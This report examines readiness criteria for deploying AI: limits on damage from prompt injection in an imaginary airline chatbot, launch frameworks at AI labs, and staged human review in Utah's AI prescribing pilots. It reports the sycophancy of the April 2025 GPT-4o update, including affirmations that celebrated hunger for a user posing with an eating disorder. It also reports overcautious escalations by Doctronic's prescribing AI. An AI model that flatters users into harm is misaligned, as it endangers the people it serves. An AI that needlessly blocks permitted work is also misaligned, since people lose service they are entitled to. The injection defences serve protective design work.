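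Any maximum success rate applies only to attackers like those in the test. When Gray Swan trained Shade for longer and on more varied attacks, Shade's success rate against the same model rose sixfold. The airline should therefore give its result an expiry date. The criterion also counts all successes equally, although a false phone number may reach three customers on a page about a remote guesthouse and thousands on a page about an airport hotel.

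### Working out a limit on the damage

Suppose a customer uploads a death certificate to the refund chatbot and asks for the bereavement fare. The file comes from outside the airline, so it could contain an injection. For this criterion, the airline assumes an injection in the file has taken complete control of the model, and relies on four limits that the model can't change.

- **Restricted tools.** The chatbot can read a booking and request a refund. It has no tool for sending email, changing payment details or searching for other passengers.
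- **Separate permissions.** The booking system checks the customer's own login, so the chatbot can't open anyone else's booking. A separate copy of the model, with no tools, reads the certificate and passes on only a name and a date.
- **Fixed checks.** Ordinary code sends refunds only to the card that paid, allows one per ticket, and pauses all automatic refunds once they reach $2,000 in a day.
- **Human confirmation.** An employee approves any refund above $200 after looking at the certificate and the booking record. The employee doesn't rely on the model's summary, which an attacker could have written.

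The separate copy follows a rule that David C quotes from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger who wrote a document has no right to issue refunds, so the model that reads it has no right to either. The name and date it passes on could still be false, but they can't carry an instruction to the copy that has the tools. Microsoft's related approach, FIDES, uses fixed information-flow rules to prevent indirect injection in agents, according to PYMNTS.

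Engineers test these limits by replacing the model with a program that requests everything an attacker might want, such as another customer's booking, a refund to a new card or a second refund on one ticket. Every such request must fail. Ordinary code enforces the limits and always gives the same result for the same input, so the engineers need to test each rule and its combinations with other rules, but they don't need to repeat each test thousands of times. They could still miss a bug, and they have to rerun the tests whenever someone adds a tool.

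Limits on damage also remain more effective than model resistance when attacks improve. Suppose attackers make 10,000 attempts a year, 0.1% succeed, and each success costs $5,000. The yearly loss is $50,000. A model that is ten times as resistant reduces it to $5,000, while a $200 limit on unapproved refunds reduces it to $2,000 with the original model. If someone then finds an attack that works 10% of the time on either model, the loss is $5 million without the limit and at most $200,000 with it. The daily maximum would also stop a burst of attacks after ten refunds.

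These limits have drawbacks. Honest customers with larger refunds have to wait for an employee, who may approve requests without much thought, as FINRA's figures on supervisors suggest. An attacker could use up the $2,000 early each morning, leaving everyone else to wait for staff. None of the four limits stops the refund chatbot from telling a customer something false, so it must also stay within the maximum attack success rate.

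## How AI companies decide whether to launch

Before launching a new language model, companies check whether it could help someone build a weapon or carry out a major cyberattack, and they have published frameworks for this. They also check its everyday behaviour, such as whether it gets facts right, gives harmful advice or manipulates people. They publish many results from these everyday tests but few rules about which results would stop a launch, even though people using an airline's chatbot are far more likely to get a wrong or flattering answer than instructions for building a weapon.

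### Frameworks for severe risks

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own development. OpenAI rates a model "High" in one of these areas if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" if it could open new ones. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A High model needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them even during development. Assigning these levels is mostly a matter of judgment. For example, a model is High for biology if it gives "meaningful" help to a novice who wants to make a known threat. Testers can ask the model hundreds of laboratory questions, but there is no published score above which its help counts as meaningful.

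Google DeepMind and Microsoft have similar 2025 frameworks. Google DeepMind describes its "critical capability levels" in words and runs early-warning tests that should catch a model before it reaches one. Microsoft rates models as low, medium, high or critical risk, and does not deploy a high or critical one until safeguards reduce the risk to medium or low.

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic used to promise to pause whenever a model's capabilities outpaced the company's safeguards. *The pause Anthropic deleted*, an anonymous critic's page, reports that version 3.0 of the policy dropped this promise on 24 February 2026. Anthropic now commits to pausing only if its leaders judge that it is ahead in the AI race and that the danger is "material". The page quotes Anthropic as arguing that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong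 protections.

The table shows who makes the decision under the 2025 versions of the four frameworks.

| Company | Who reviews the evidence | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff | Company leaders; a committee of the board can delay a release |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Officer | The officer and the chief executive |
| Google DeepMind | Internal safety and responsibility councils | The same councils |
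| Microsoft | Staff who write up the tests and recommend a decision | Executives in charge of AI governance, or their delegates |

Apart from OpenAI's board committee, everyone in the table works for the company that wants to launch. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest developers to publish and follow such a framework, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The companies still choose their own thresholds, as lenders will under the EU's AI Act.

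The companies also disagree about which risks belong in a framework. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025 and left it to its usage rules and its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework that September. A very persuasive model could therefore face the strictest review at Google DeepMind but an ordinary one at OpenAI.

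### Reviews of everyday behaviour

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), written after a launch went wrong, gives the fullest public description of an ordinary launch review. Staff first ran offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality. Internal experts then did "vibe checks" by talking to the model. Safety evaluations followed, with red teaming for the most advanced models. If the model still looked like an improvement, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving a small number of users the new version and comparing their ratings and usage with everyone else's.

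Only the safety evaluations could normally block a launch, and those mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also measured hallucination and deception, but mainly to track progress. A new version that refused malicious requests could in principle have passed even if it misled ordinary users slightly more often than the previous version. OpenAI mentions a "safety bar" but does not specify the threshold.

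The other three companies reveal less about how they decide. In its model reports, Google DeepMind describes "assurance" tests by people outside the development team, who keep their prompts secret from the developers and report to an internal council. This keeps a model from learning to satisfy the guide its graders use. Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard requires product teams to write an impact assessment and to refer sensitive uses, such as those that could injure someone or affect their legal rights, to a central office. Anthropic publishes long system cards but reports some scores, such as those for prompt injection, without stating a minimum for launch.

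### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and made it markedly sycophantic. OpenAI published two accounts within a week. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much weight on short-term feedback. The second explains how the update passed the company's checks.

OpenAI trained the model by reinforcement learning. The model writes several replies, software scores them with a mix of reward signals, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked good on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

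A small change in the weight given to user ratings can make training favour flattery. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and user ratings have the rest, the honest reply scores higher overall, 0.74 to 0.66. If the main signal has 60%, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68.

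The offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI launched the model despite the testers' unease because users had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

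The rollout of the new ChatGPT model began on Thursday 24 April and went from a small trial to all 500 million weekly users in two days. Staff monitored it for two days, and by Sunday they could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model, to reduce the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Users had the faulty model for two to three days before the first fix and for up to five days in all.

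The model's flattery was less serious than its other behaviour. According to OpenAI, it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive acts. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats an example from Bloomberg, in which someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger and dizziness. ChatGPT supplied them, including "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger".

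The A/B test used the wrong measure, so a larger test would not have caught this. Suppose ten users in the trial say they plan to stop taking their medication, the model praises the plan, and all ten give a thumbs-up. Those ratings raise the new version's score. With a million users instead of a thousand, OpenAI would have known the approval rate more precisely but still counted each dangerous reply as a success. GOV.UK Chat's satisfaction surveys have a milder form of the same weakness.

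### What can block a launch now

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the evidence came from proxy measures or testers' impressions and the A/B test looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to the launch process, let volunteers try some versions early, and announce even minor updates along with their known limitations.

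Some of this is visible in later releases. The system card for GPT-5, from August 2025, includes a sycophancy test in which the main model scored 0.052, against 0.145 for GPT-4o (lower is less sycophantic). In October 2025 OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests for new models. OpenAI didn't publish a passing score in either case, so outsiders can't tell how sycophantic a model would have to be for the company to hold it back. Of the five parts of a readiness criterion, OpenAI has published measures and a consequence of failing, but no threshold or level of confidence.

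Setting a threshold for testers' impressions is harder, but a company can still fix a rule in advance. The imaginary airline could have ten people spend a day with each new version, write down their doubts before talking to one another, and delay the launch if at least two object. Suppose each tester has a 40% chance of sensing a real problem and a 5% chance of objecting to a good version. If they judge independently, the rule stops a bad version about 95% of the time and a good one about 9% of the time. The airline should use the delay to properly test whatever the testers noticed, so a false alarm would set the launch back a few days. Under such a rule, the testers who found GPT-4o "slightly off" might have delayed it without having to argue that their impressions outweighed the A/B results.

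### Anthropic's pause on new releases

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had "recently paused" the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the guardrails that detect attempts to use a model for harm. Anthropic had found that these classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Johnson (2026) quotes this passage in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. Amodei (2026) presents the pause and other measures as voluntary first steps towards rules that should bind the whole industry.

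In the same essay, Amodei announced a training delay separate from the release pause. Anthropic has postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. The six weeks apply to training, so the release pause has no stated length. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, distinguishes the two delays, but Johnson describes the six weeks as time to strengthen the safeguards of a model awaiting release. Anthropic also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing. Models already on sale, including Claude Fable 5.2, remain available, so businesses that use them don't have to change anything.

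The pause ends when Anthropic decides the classifiers are good enough. Anthropic may well have internal numbers, but the passage gives no catch rate, false-alarm rate or set of test attacks, so nobody outside the company can check whether it has met the condition.

Anthropic could state its launch criterion in measurable terms. Suppose one in 1,000 dangerous requests that get past the classifiers leads to real harm with the current model, and one in 200 with a more capable one. To keep the expected harm the same for the same number of dangerous requests, Anthropic would have to cut the share that gets through from 5% to 1%. It could require the classifiers to catch all of 299 unfamiliar attacks, which would support the 1% limit at 95% confidence for attacks of that kind. It could also require them to block no more than 0.1% of legitimate requests. An attacker would learn very little from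 the 1% figure, so Anthropic could publish both limits and keep the test attacks secret, much as MLCommons keeps the official prompts for AILuminate secret.

The table sorts the main criteria by how much an outsider can check.

| Criterion | Type of threshold |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's definition of severe harm | Numerical, but it describes the harm and not a test score |
| OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft's levels for weapons and cyberattacks | Judgment, guided by written descriptions |
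| Anthropic's condition for pausing under version 3.0 | Judgment of its own leaders |
| OpenAI's review of personality, deception and reliability | Judgment, partly from testers' impressions |
| OpenAI's safety bar for harmful requests | Unpublished |
| Anthropic's standard for misuse classifiers | Unpublished |

### What a business can take from the maker's tests

An airline that builds its chatbot on another company's model has to decide how far to rely on the model maker's evidence. It can rely on that evidence most for severe risks, because testing whether a model can help with a biological weapon takes specialists and dangerous knowledge that the airline doesn't have. For most other risks, the maker's results can help the airline choose between models, but they don't show that its chatbot is ready, because the maker never tested the model with the airline's instructions, documents, tools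 and customers.

| Risk | What the maker's tests provide | What the airline has to test |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Nearly all the evidence | Whether its own instructions have weakened the model's refusals |
| Wrong answers | A rough comparison of models | Its own fare questions, with its own documents |
| Harmful answers | Scores by category, sometimes by language | Its own policy, its customers' languages and over-refusal |
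| Prompt injection | A rough comparison of models | The pages its chatbot reads and the limits on its tools |
| Sycophancy | Whether the maker tests for it, and the trend between versions | Customers who assume the wrong answer |

This division lets the airline focus on the tests that nobody else can run. It might try only 59 requests for dangerous help, which would be enough to reveal whether its own instructions had seriously weakened the model's refusals. If the model refused all 59, that would support a failure rate below 5%. The airline could spend the rest of its time on the 2,995 fare questions needed to support its 0.1% limit.

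Sycophancy is easy to test. The airline writes 299 fare questions and puts each one to the chatbot in two separate conversations. The customer asks neutrally in the first and assumes the wrong answer in the second, as in "I can claim this after the flight, right?" If a right answer becomes a wrong one, the pair fails. No failures in 299 pairs would support a 1% limit on the failure rate. The airline could add a third version in which the customer argues back and mentions a colleague who said yes. A chatbot with GPT-4o's sycophancy might do well on the neutral questions but give in when the customer assumes the wrong answer or argues back.

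Before relying on any of the maker's scores, the airline should ask which version of the model was tested and whether the guardrails used in the test come with the product it is buying. A company may run extra checks in its own consumer app that business customers do not get. The airline should also ask how it will be told about changes. OpenAI did not proactively announce its April update because it expected the changes to be subtle, and its release notes gave too little detail about them.

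After *Moffatt*, the airline can't expect the model maker's good results to protect it from a customer's claim. Amodei's essay, as quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), accepts that AI companies should be responsible for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, with responsibility divided according to fault. On that principle, the model maker might share the cost if it had concealed a known defect. If the airline had left an outdated fares page in its documents, the fault would be the airline's.

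### Who should decide

The best argument for letting companies decide when to launch is that their staff know the models best and can act fastest. OpenAI identified the problem with GPT-4o, reduced it and withdrew the update in less than a week, which few regulators could match. Anthropic held back releases although no law required it to. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) lists the paused launches among the company's voluntary practices. Defenders of flexible policies add that AI changes quickly, and that a rigid promise can commit a company to measures that no longer improve safety. A fixed test score, for example, could well be out of date within a year.

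Leaving the decision to the company is less reassuring when a delay is expensive. Anthropic raised $81 billion in its stock market debut on 19 November (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*), and its new shareholders will want revenue from new models. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, observes that Anthropic sometimes, but not always, does the right thing when doing so hurts its own interests. The change to its scaling policy also shows the risk of relying on a voluntary promise, which the company that made it can rewrite.

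Amodei also wants outside review, with compulsory testing by government agencies or organisations they license, and evaluators inside each company who have roughly the access of an employee. Anthropic has already brought in evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture. Amodei also wants the government to be able to block a release that poses an unacceptable risk, through a defined procedure that prevents arbitrary or secret decisions. *Alex Amadori's Shortform* quotes an earlier essay in which Amodei compared frontier models to airplanes, which have to pass technical tests before anyone may use them.

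Airplanes are an imperfect comparison because there are no agreed tests for dangerous models like those engineers use for wings. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, concedes that risk assessment currently can't avoid disputed judgment calls, but would still rather have a government that can block releases than let companies weigh the public's risks against their own benefits. This seems right for severe risks, because a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had no part in the decision, and no company could pay for the damage.

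For everyday behaviour, the case for an outside veto is weaker. A reviewer who had seen only OpenAI's offline scores and A/B results would probably have approved the GPT-4o update as well. An evaluator inside the company might have heard about the testers' doubts, but only if someone had mentioned them. Making companies publish their launch tests and pass marks before each release would be cheaper and probably more useful. If OpenAI had done so in March 2025, readers could have seen that none of its tests covered sycophancy.

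## Removing human review in stages

A company can release a model in stages, widening use or reducing human review gradually, with conditions for each stage. OpenAI widened use in 2019 by releasing its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months and looking for signs of misuse between releases. GOV.UK Chat's quiet release before its official launch also let staff watch early use. Reducing review is a separate decision, and some of the best-documented attempts are in health care, where the law often requires a professional's approval.

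### Five levels of supervision

The table shows what would happen under each level of supervision if the imaginary airline's chatbot wrongly told a bereaved customer to claim the reduced fare after the flight.

| Level | When a person checks | What happens to the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | Any time, since customers never see the model's replies | It misleads nobody, because staff answer the customer |
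| Approval of every reply | Before the customer sees it | The employee can correct it |
| Live observation, with power to interrupt | During the conversation | The customer reads it, but the observer can step in before the flight |
| Review of every reply afterwards | Hours or days later | The customer may have flown, and the airline can only apologise and pay |
| Sampling | Later, for a small share of replies | At a 5% sample, reviewers never see 19 out of 20 such answers |

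A silent trial, which the FDA calls a "shadow" deployment, gives the cleanest comparison between the model and staff, because staff don't see the model's replies and so can't rely on them. But it can test only one reply at a time. If the model asks when the customer is flying, the customer never sees the question, so the trial can't show what the model would have written after getting an answer.

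Once employees approve replies, the airline can calculate an agreement rate, the share of AI decisions that human reviewers accept. To measure how often complacent reviewers let errors through, the airline can add some deliberately wrong drafts to the queue and use software to stop them from reaching customers. If reviewers accept ten out of 50 of these, they miss about a fifth of errors, so a disagreement rate of 2% on real drafts would suggest a true error rate of about 2.5%.

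The levels also differ in labour cost. At three minutes per conversation, approving the replies in the airline's 20,000 monthly fare conversations takes 1,000 hours. Reading them all afterwards takes just as long, although customers no longer wait for approval. Reviewing a 5% sample takes only 50 hours, which gives a company a financial reason to move to sampling quickly.

### Therabot and AMIE

Dartmouth researchers' trial of the therapy chatbot Therabot, published in March 2025, shows what close supervision involves. The researchers recruited 210 adults who had symptoms of depression or anxiety or were at high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned 106 to use Therabot for four weeks and put the other 104 on a waiting list. Symptoms fell by an average of 51% among users with depression.

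Staff read the conversations after Therabot had sent its messages, so the supervision was closer to review soon afterwards than to live observation. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as a participant expressing suicidal thoughts, and another 13 times to correct the chatbot, for example when it gave medical advice. Participants used Therabot for a little over six hours each on average, so staff made about one correction for every 50 hours of use.

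The trial therefore tested Therabot with staff reading its conversations. It doesn't show what would have happened in those 28 cases without them, and a company that removed the staff would be launching a version the trial didn't test.

Google tested AMIE, its medical chatbot, under live human observation in a study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, published in 2026. A hundred adults chatted with AMIE in the days before an urgent care appointment. It took their medical history and suggested possible diagnoses for them to discuss with the doctor. Safety supervisors watched every conversation in real time and could stop it if it met criteria set in advance, but never needed to. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the eventual diagnosis in 90% of cases. Reviewers who didn't know which treatment plans came from AMIE rated AMIE's plans about as safe as the doctors' plans,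 but less practical and less cost-effective.

Supervisors stopped none of the 100 conversations, which puts the upper confidence bound on the rate of stops at about 3%. The rate of ordinary mistakes could be much higher, since supervisors stopped conversations only for danger. Every patient also later saw a doctor, who could correct mistakes. Watching each conversation takes about as much staff time as holding it, so live observation suits a trial better than a permanent service.

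### Doctronic's contract with Utah

Utah has gone further than either study, because it plans to let AI issue prescriptions that no doctor has seen. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can work with a profession's regulator to relax a state rule for one company for a limited time. Its first medical agreement is with Doctronic, a startup whose AI renews prescriptions. All three parties signed the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* in October 2025, despite the word "draft" in its heading, and the state announced the pilot in January 2026.

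A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network of prescription records, and passes the case to a doctor if it finds a newer dose or schedule. The chatbot then asks about the patient's condition, side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests. If it finds a renewal appropriate, it can authorise 30, 60 or 90 days' supply; otherwise it passes the case to a doctor. It may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The eligible drugs, about 190 in all, treat conditions such as asthma, high blood pressure and depression.

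The contract reduces human review in three phases:

1. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews every decision before a prescription goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, the AI sends prescriptions itself and a doctor reviews every decision afterwards.
3. After that, doctors review 5–10% of renewals each month.

In phase one, the doctor approves only the prescription. The chatbot's questions and explanations go directly to the patient from the first day, so a doctor can check them only after the patient has read them.

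For each phase, the contract lists "benchmarks", such as the share of decisions on which the doctor and the AI agree, but sets no threshold or confidence level for any of them. Agreement across Doctronic's 250 test patients could be 85% or 99%, and the contract would provide no basis for deciding whether either was good enough.

### Where other accounts differ from the contract

Later accounts describe the phases differently. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, by the law firm Dinsmore, describes doctors checking the first 250 renewals in each drug class and then a random sample of about 10%. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* also gives 10% sampling for phase two.

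The figure of 250 per class comes from an amendment. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medications now advances separately, once Doctronic has filled 250 prescriptions in that group and the office approves the move. The office lists no change for the next 1,000 patients, so on the published terms doctors should still check every decision in phase two, rather than one in ten.

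The amendment makes phase one more informative. Under the original rule, the 250 patients could have included 100 on blood pressure drugs and only three on blood thinners. The contract lists at least nine drug classes. If the office uses them as its groups, doctors will check at least 2,250 renewals before the last group advances.

However, the contract counted patients, while the amended rule counts prescriptions. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-chief executive, told Fierce Healthcare that many people come back almost immediately for a second or third prescription. If 250 prescriptions came from 100 patients, and prescriptions for the same patient had a correlation of 0.2, they would provide only about as much information as 192 independent prescriptions.

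### Legion's gates in numbers

Legion Health's AI renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs such as common antidepressants. Its agreement with Utah sets thresholds for reducing doctors' review, according to a summary by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Doctors review the first 250 requests before the prescription goes out, and the AI's decisions must match theirs in more than 98% of cases. They review the next 1,000 afterwards, and the decisions must match in more than 99%. Monthly random sampling follows. The AI must also hand the patient to a clinician at certain "hard stops", which include suicidality, signs of mania, pregnancy and severe side effects.

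To pass the 98% gate, Legion can have at most four disagreements in 250. If p is the true disagreement rate and the cases are independent, the chance of passing is the sum of the chances of zero, one, two, three and four disagreements:

P(pass) = Σ C(250, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(250 − i), for i = 0 to 4

An AI with a true disagreement rate of exactly 2% should fail the gate, but it passes about 44% of the time. Four disagreements in 250 are compatible with a true rate of up to about 3.6%. The 99% gate allows nine disagreements in 1,000, which are compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.6%.

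| True disagreement rate | Passes the 98% gate | Passes the 99% gate | Passes both | Disputed decisions expected in the 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99% | 97% | 96% | 5 |
| 1% | 89% | 46% | 41% | 10 |
| 2% | 44% | Under 1% | Under 1% | 20 |
| 3% | 13% | Under 1% | Under 1% | 30 |

Together the gates are fairly strict, since an AI with a 2% disagreement rate almost never passes both. Their weakness is their order, because an AI that passes the 98% gate by luck makes 1,000 decisions on its own before the 99% gate can stop it. At a true rate of 2%, doctors would dispute about 20 of those decisions, some of them after the patient had started taking the pills. The danger depends on how soon a doctor reviews each decision. A same-day review may catch a prescription while it is still at the pharmacy, but a review a month later may come after the patient has finished the supply. The office's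 summary of Legion's terms gives no deadline for the review.

To show with 95% confidence that the disagreement rate is below 2%, Utah could allow only one disagreement in 250 requests. But an AI with a true rate of 0.5% would then pass only about 64% of the time. A limit of five disagreements in 523 requests would pass that AI about 95% of the time, and an AI with a 2% rate only 5% of the time. Doctors would have to approve roughly twice as many requests in advance, which seems reasonable before the AI starts to prescribe alone.

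### What counts as agreement

Doctronic's results from its first five months, which the state published in May 2026, show how much such gates depend on how agreement is defined. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. The reviewing doctor accepted 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9%. A second doctor then reviewed the disputed cases, and Fierce Healthcare reports that at least one of the two doctors accepted the renewal 97% of the time. Doctors also judged 31% of the escalations overly cautious.

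These percentages give at least four possible agreement rates. The table compares them with the 95% that Utah requires of newer pilots and with Legion's 98% threshold, though neither applies to Doctronic.

| What counts as agreement | Rate | At least 95%? | Above 98%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first doctor accepts the renewal | 91% | No | No |
| Either doctor accepts the renewal | 97% | Yes | No |
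| The first doctor accepts the AI's decision, whether to renew or escalate | 85% | No | No |
| Either doctor accepts the renewal, and every escalation counts as correct | About 98% | Yes | Too close to tell from rounded figures |

The 85% figure counts unnecessary escalations as errors. That makes sense for measuring usefulness but not safety, since the patient still gets a doctor. The 97% figure is more relevant to safety, but the second doctor saw just the disputed cases, so their review could only raise the score. If the second doctor had reviewed every renewal and also objected to 9%, at least one doctor would have objected to 15%, since both objected to 3%. Requiring both doctors to accept would then have given a score of 85% instead of 97%.

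Disagreement doesn't always mean the AI is wrong. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. If doctors agree with each other only about 91% of the time, another doctor in the AI's place would also fail a gate that requires 98% agreement. Legion could pass only if psychiatric renewals are easier to agree on or if its definition of agreement is looser, and the office's summary doesn't define agreement.

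Agreement doesn't always mean the AI is right either, because the doctors based their decisions on information the AI had gathered. If the chatbot failed to ask about dizziness, the doctor would see a record that didn't mention it and could agree with a bad renewal. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own doctors, although the state has begun an independent evaluation. A stronger test would have outside doctors interview a random sample of the patients before seeing what the AI had recommended.

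The sample was also small. If the 91% came from 100 recommendations, for example, the true disagreement rate could be as high as about 15%. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status report about three months into the pilot, Doctronic had rated the risk in its disputed cases as nonexistent, minor or minor to moderate, and the office had received no reports of serious safety incidents. This is reassuring about phase one, but because doctors were still authorising every prescription, it is weak evidence of what the AI would do alone.

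Doctronic had expected a higher score. When the state announced the pilot, Deseret News (2026) reported the company's figure of 99% agreement with doctors' treatment plans. According to the contract, that figure comes from a study of 500 remote urgent-care appointments by Doctronic's own staff and others. The AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases, and its leading diagnosis matched in 81%. The 99% figure did not predict how often doctors would accept a renewal, because the study's patients had new complaints, while the pilot's patients were seeking renewals of drugs they already took.

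The overcautious escalations amount to about 87 in every 1,000 requests. The office said publicly that overcaution was "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and that it was in no hurry to reduce the overcaution. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other chief executive, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. As with the airline's crisis guardrail, tuning could also let through some cases that the AI was right to escalate. If Doctronic retunes the AI during phase one, the office should restart the count of 250.

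### The dispute over the pilot

In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board, which learned of the agreement only after the launch, argued that a renewal is a chance to reassess the patient, and that without reassessment people may stay on an outdated or inferior treatment for months or years. It also accused the state of putting "AI or other financial motivations" before medical review. The American College of Physicians, which represents internists, had already said in 2024 that AI should complement doctors' decisions, not replace them. Phase one is consistent with that position, but phases two and three are hard to reconcile with it.

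The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that it had no financial interest in any company. It added that the AI must escalate complex or conflicting cases, and that patients and pharmacists can always ask for a doctor. Doctronic told Fierce Healthcare (*Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI*) that doctors oversee every prescription in the first phase. This doesn't address the board's main worry, which is what happens when doctors no longer oversee every prescription.

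The board compares the pilot with a proper reassessment, while Doctronic compares it with current practice. In the proposal attached to its contract, Doctronic says clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. If that is right, a chatbot that asks about side effects and interactions could be more careful than the process it replaces. The contract also limits how many times a patient can renew before seeing a clinician, which partly addresses the board's concern about years without assessment.

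When the state considered whether Doctronic should need access to patients' existing health records, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) made a similar comparison, weighing the advantages of access against the information clinicians usually have when they renew a prescription. Outside doctors could settle the argument about current practice by grading a mixture of the AI's renewals and ordinary clinics' renewals without knowing which were which, but the published results contain no such comparison. The state also has a reason not to wait for perfect evidence. All but five of Utah's counties lack enough primary care doctors in at least part of the county, so some patients may run out of medicine. But the office concedes that it doesn't yet have robust evidence of benefits.

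In *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, describes the pilot's safeguards as meaningful. According to TechTarget, the commentary also finds the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability for injuries and warns of "scope creep", in which a company changes an accepted tool with less scrutiny than the tool first received.

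The contract lets injured patients sue the company, but the state agrees not to discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on renewals that rely on the AI. The doctor's name on a prescription therefore doesn't mean the doctor reviewed it, or that the licensing authority would act if nobody did.

An outside red team found potential vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse, but the office concluded that the guardrails substantially limit the risk to typical users and that hard stops prevent unauthorised dispensing of controlled substances.

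The state changed the pilot instead of suspending it as the board had wanted. It set up a joint working group with the board, tightened the requirements on health records and continuity of care, and updated the liability terms. It also removed two drugs from the list: flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms, and butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills.

### The newer pilots

Nolla Health's pilot, which began in September 2026, lets AI start a treatment instead of only renewing one. Adults with mild or moderate acne can get creams and other topical drugs through an app. The AI uses photographs of the face and structured medical data to choose a treatment, but only from approved pathways. It selects the treatment much as a chatbot selects a template.

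ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages of review. A doctor approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500 patients, the AI prescribes alone and a doctor reviews its decisions daily. After that, doctors check a sample each week. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes a stricter general model for its pilots, in which two independent doctors approve every prescription at first. To advance, the AI needs an agreement rate of at least 95% and no missed hard stops "across hundreds of cases". Weekly reviews follow, then monthly samples of at least 10%.

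A 95% threshold is easy to pass on a small sample. If the office applied it to Nolla's first 100 patients alone, it would allow five disagreements, and the true disagreement rate could be as high as about 10%. Nolla reports that, before the pilot, clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations.

The rule against missed hard stops targets the most dangerous errors, but few patients will have a condition that tests it. If 2% of applicants are pregnant or have another condition that should stop the AI, a group of 500 patients would include about ten. Even if the AI caught all ten, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26%. The companies could test many more cases with actors or simulated records, without putting real patients at risk. To support a miss rate below 1%, the AI would have to stop correctly in all of 299 varied cases.

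State approval also leaves federal questions unresolved. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones. She asks whether Nolla's software is a medical device that needs FDA review, and whether federal law allows AI to prescribe at all. The office says its agreements affect only state rules and do not interfere with the FDA's authority.

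| Pilot | What the AI may do | Review before issue | Review after issue | Published threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Renew about 190 common drugs | 250 prescriptions in each medication group | Next 1,000 patients, then 5–10% a month | None |
| Legion | Renew psychiatric drugs | 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests, then monthly samples | Above 98%, then above 99% |
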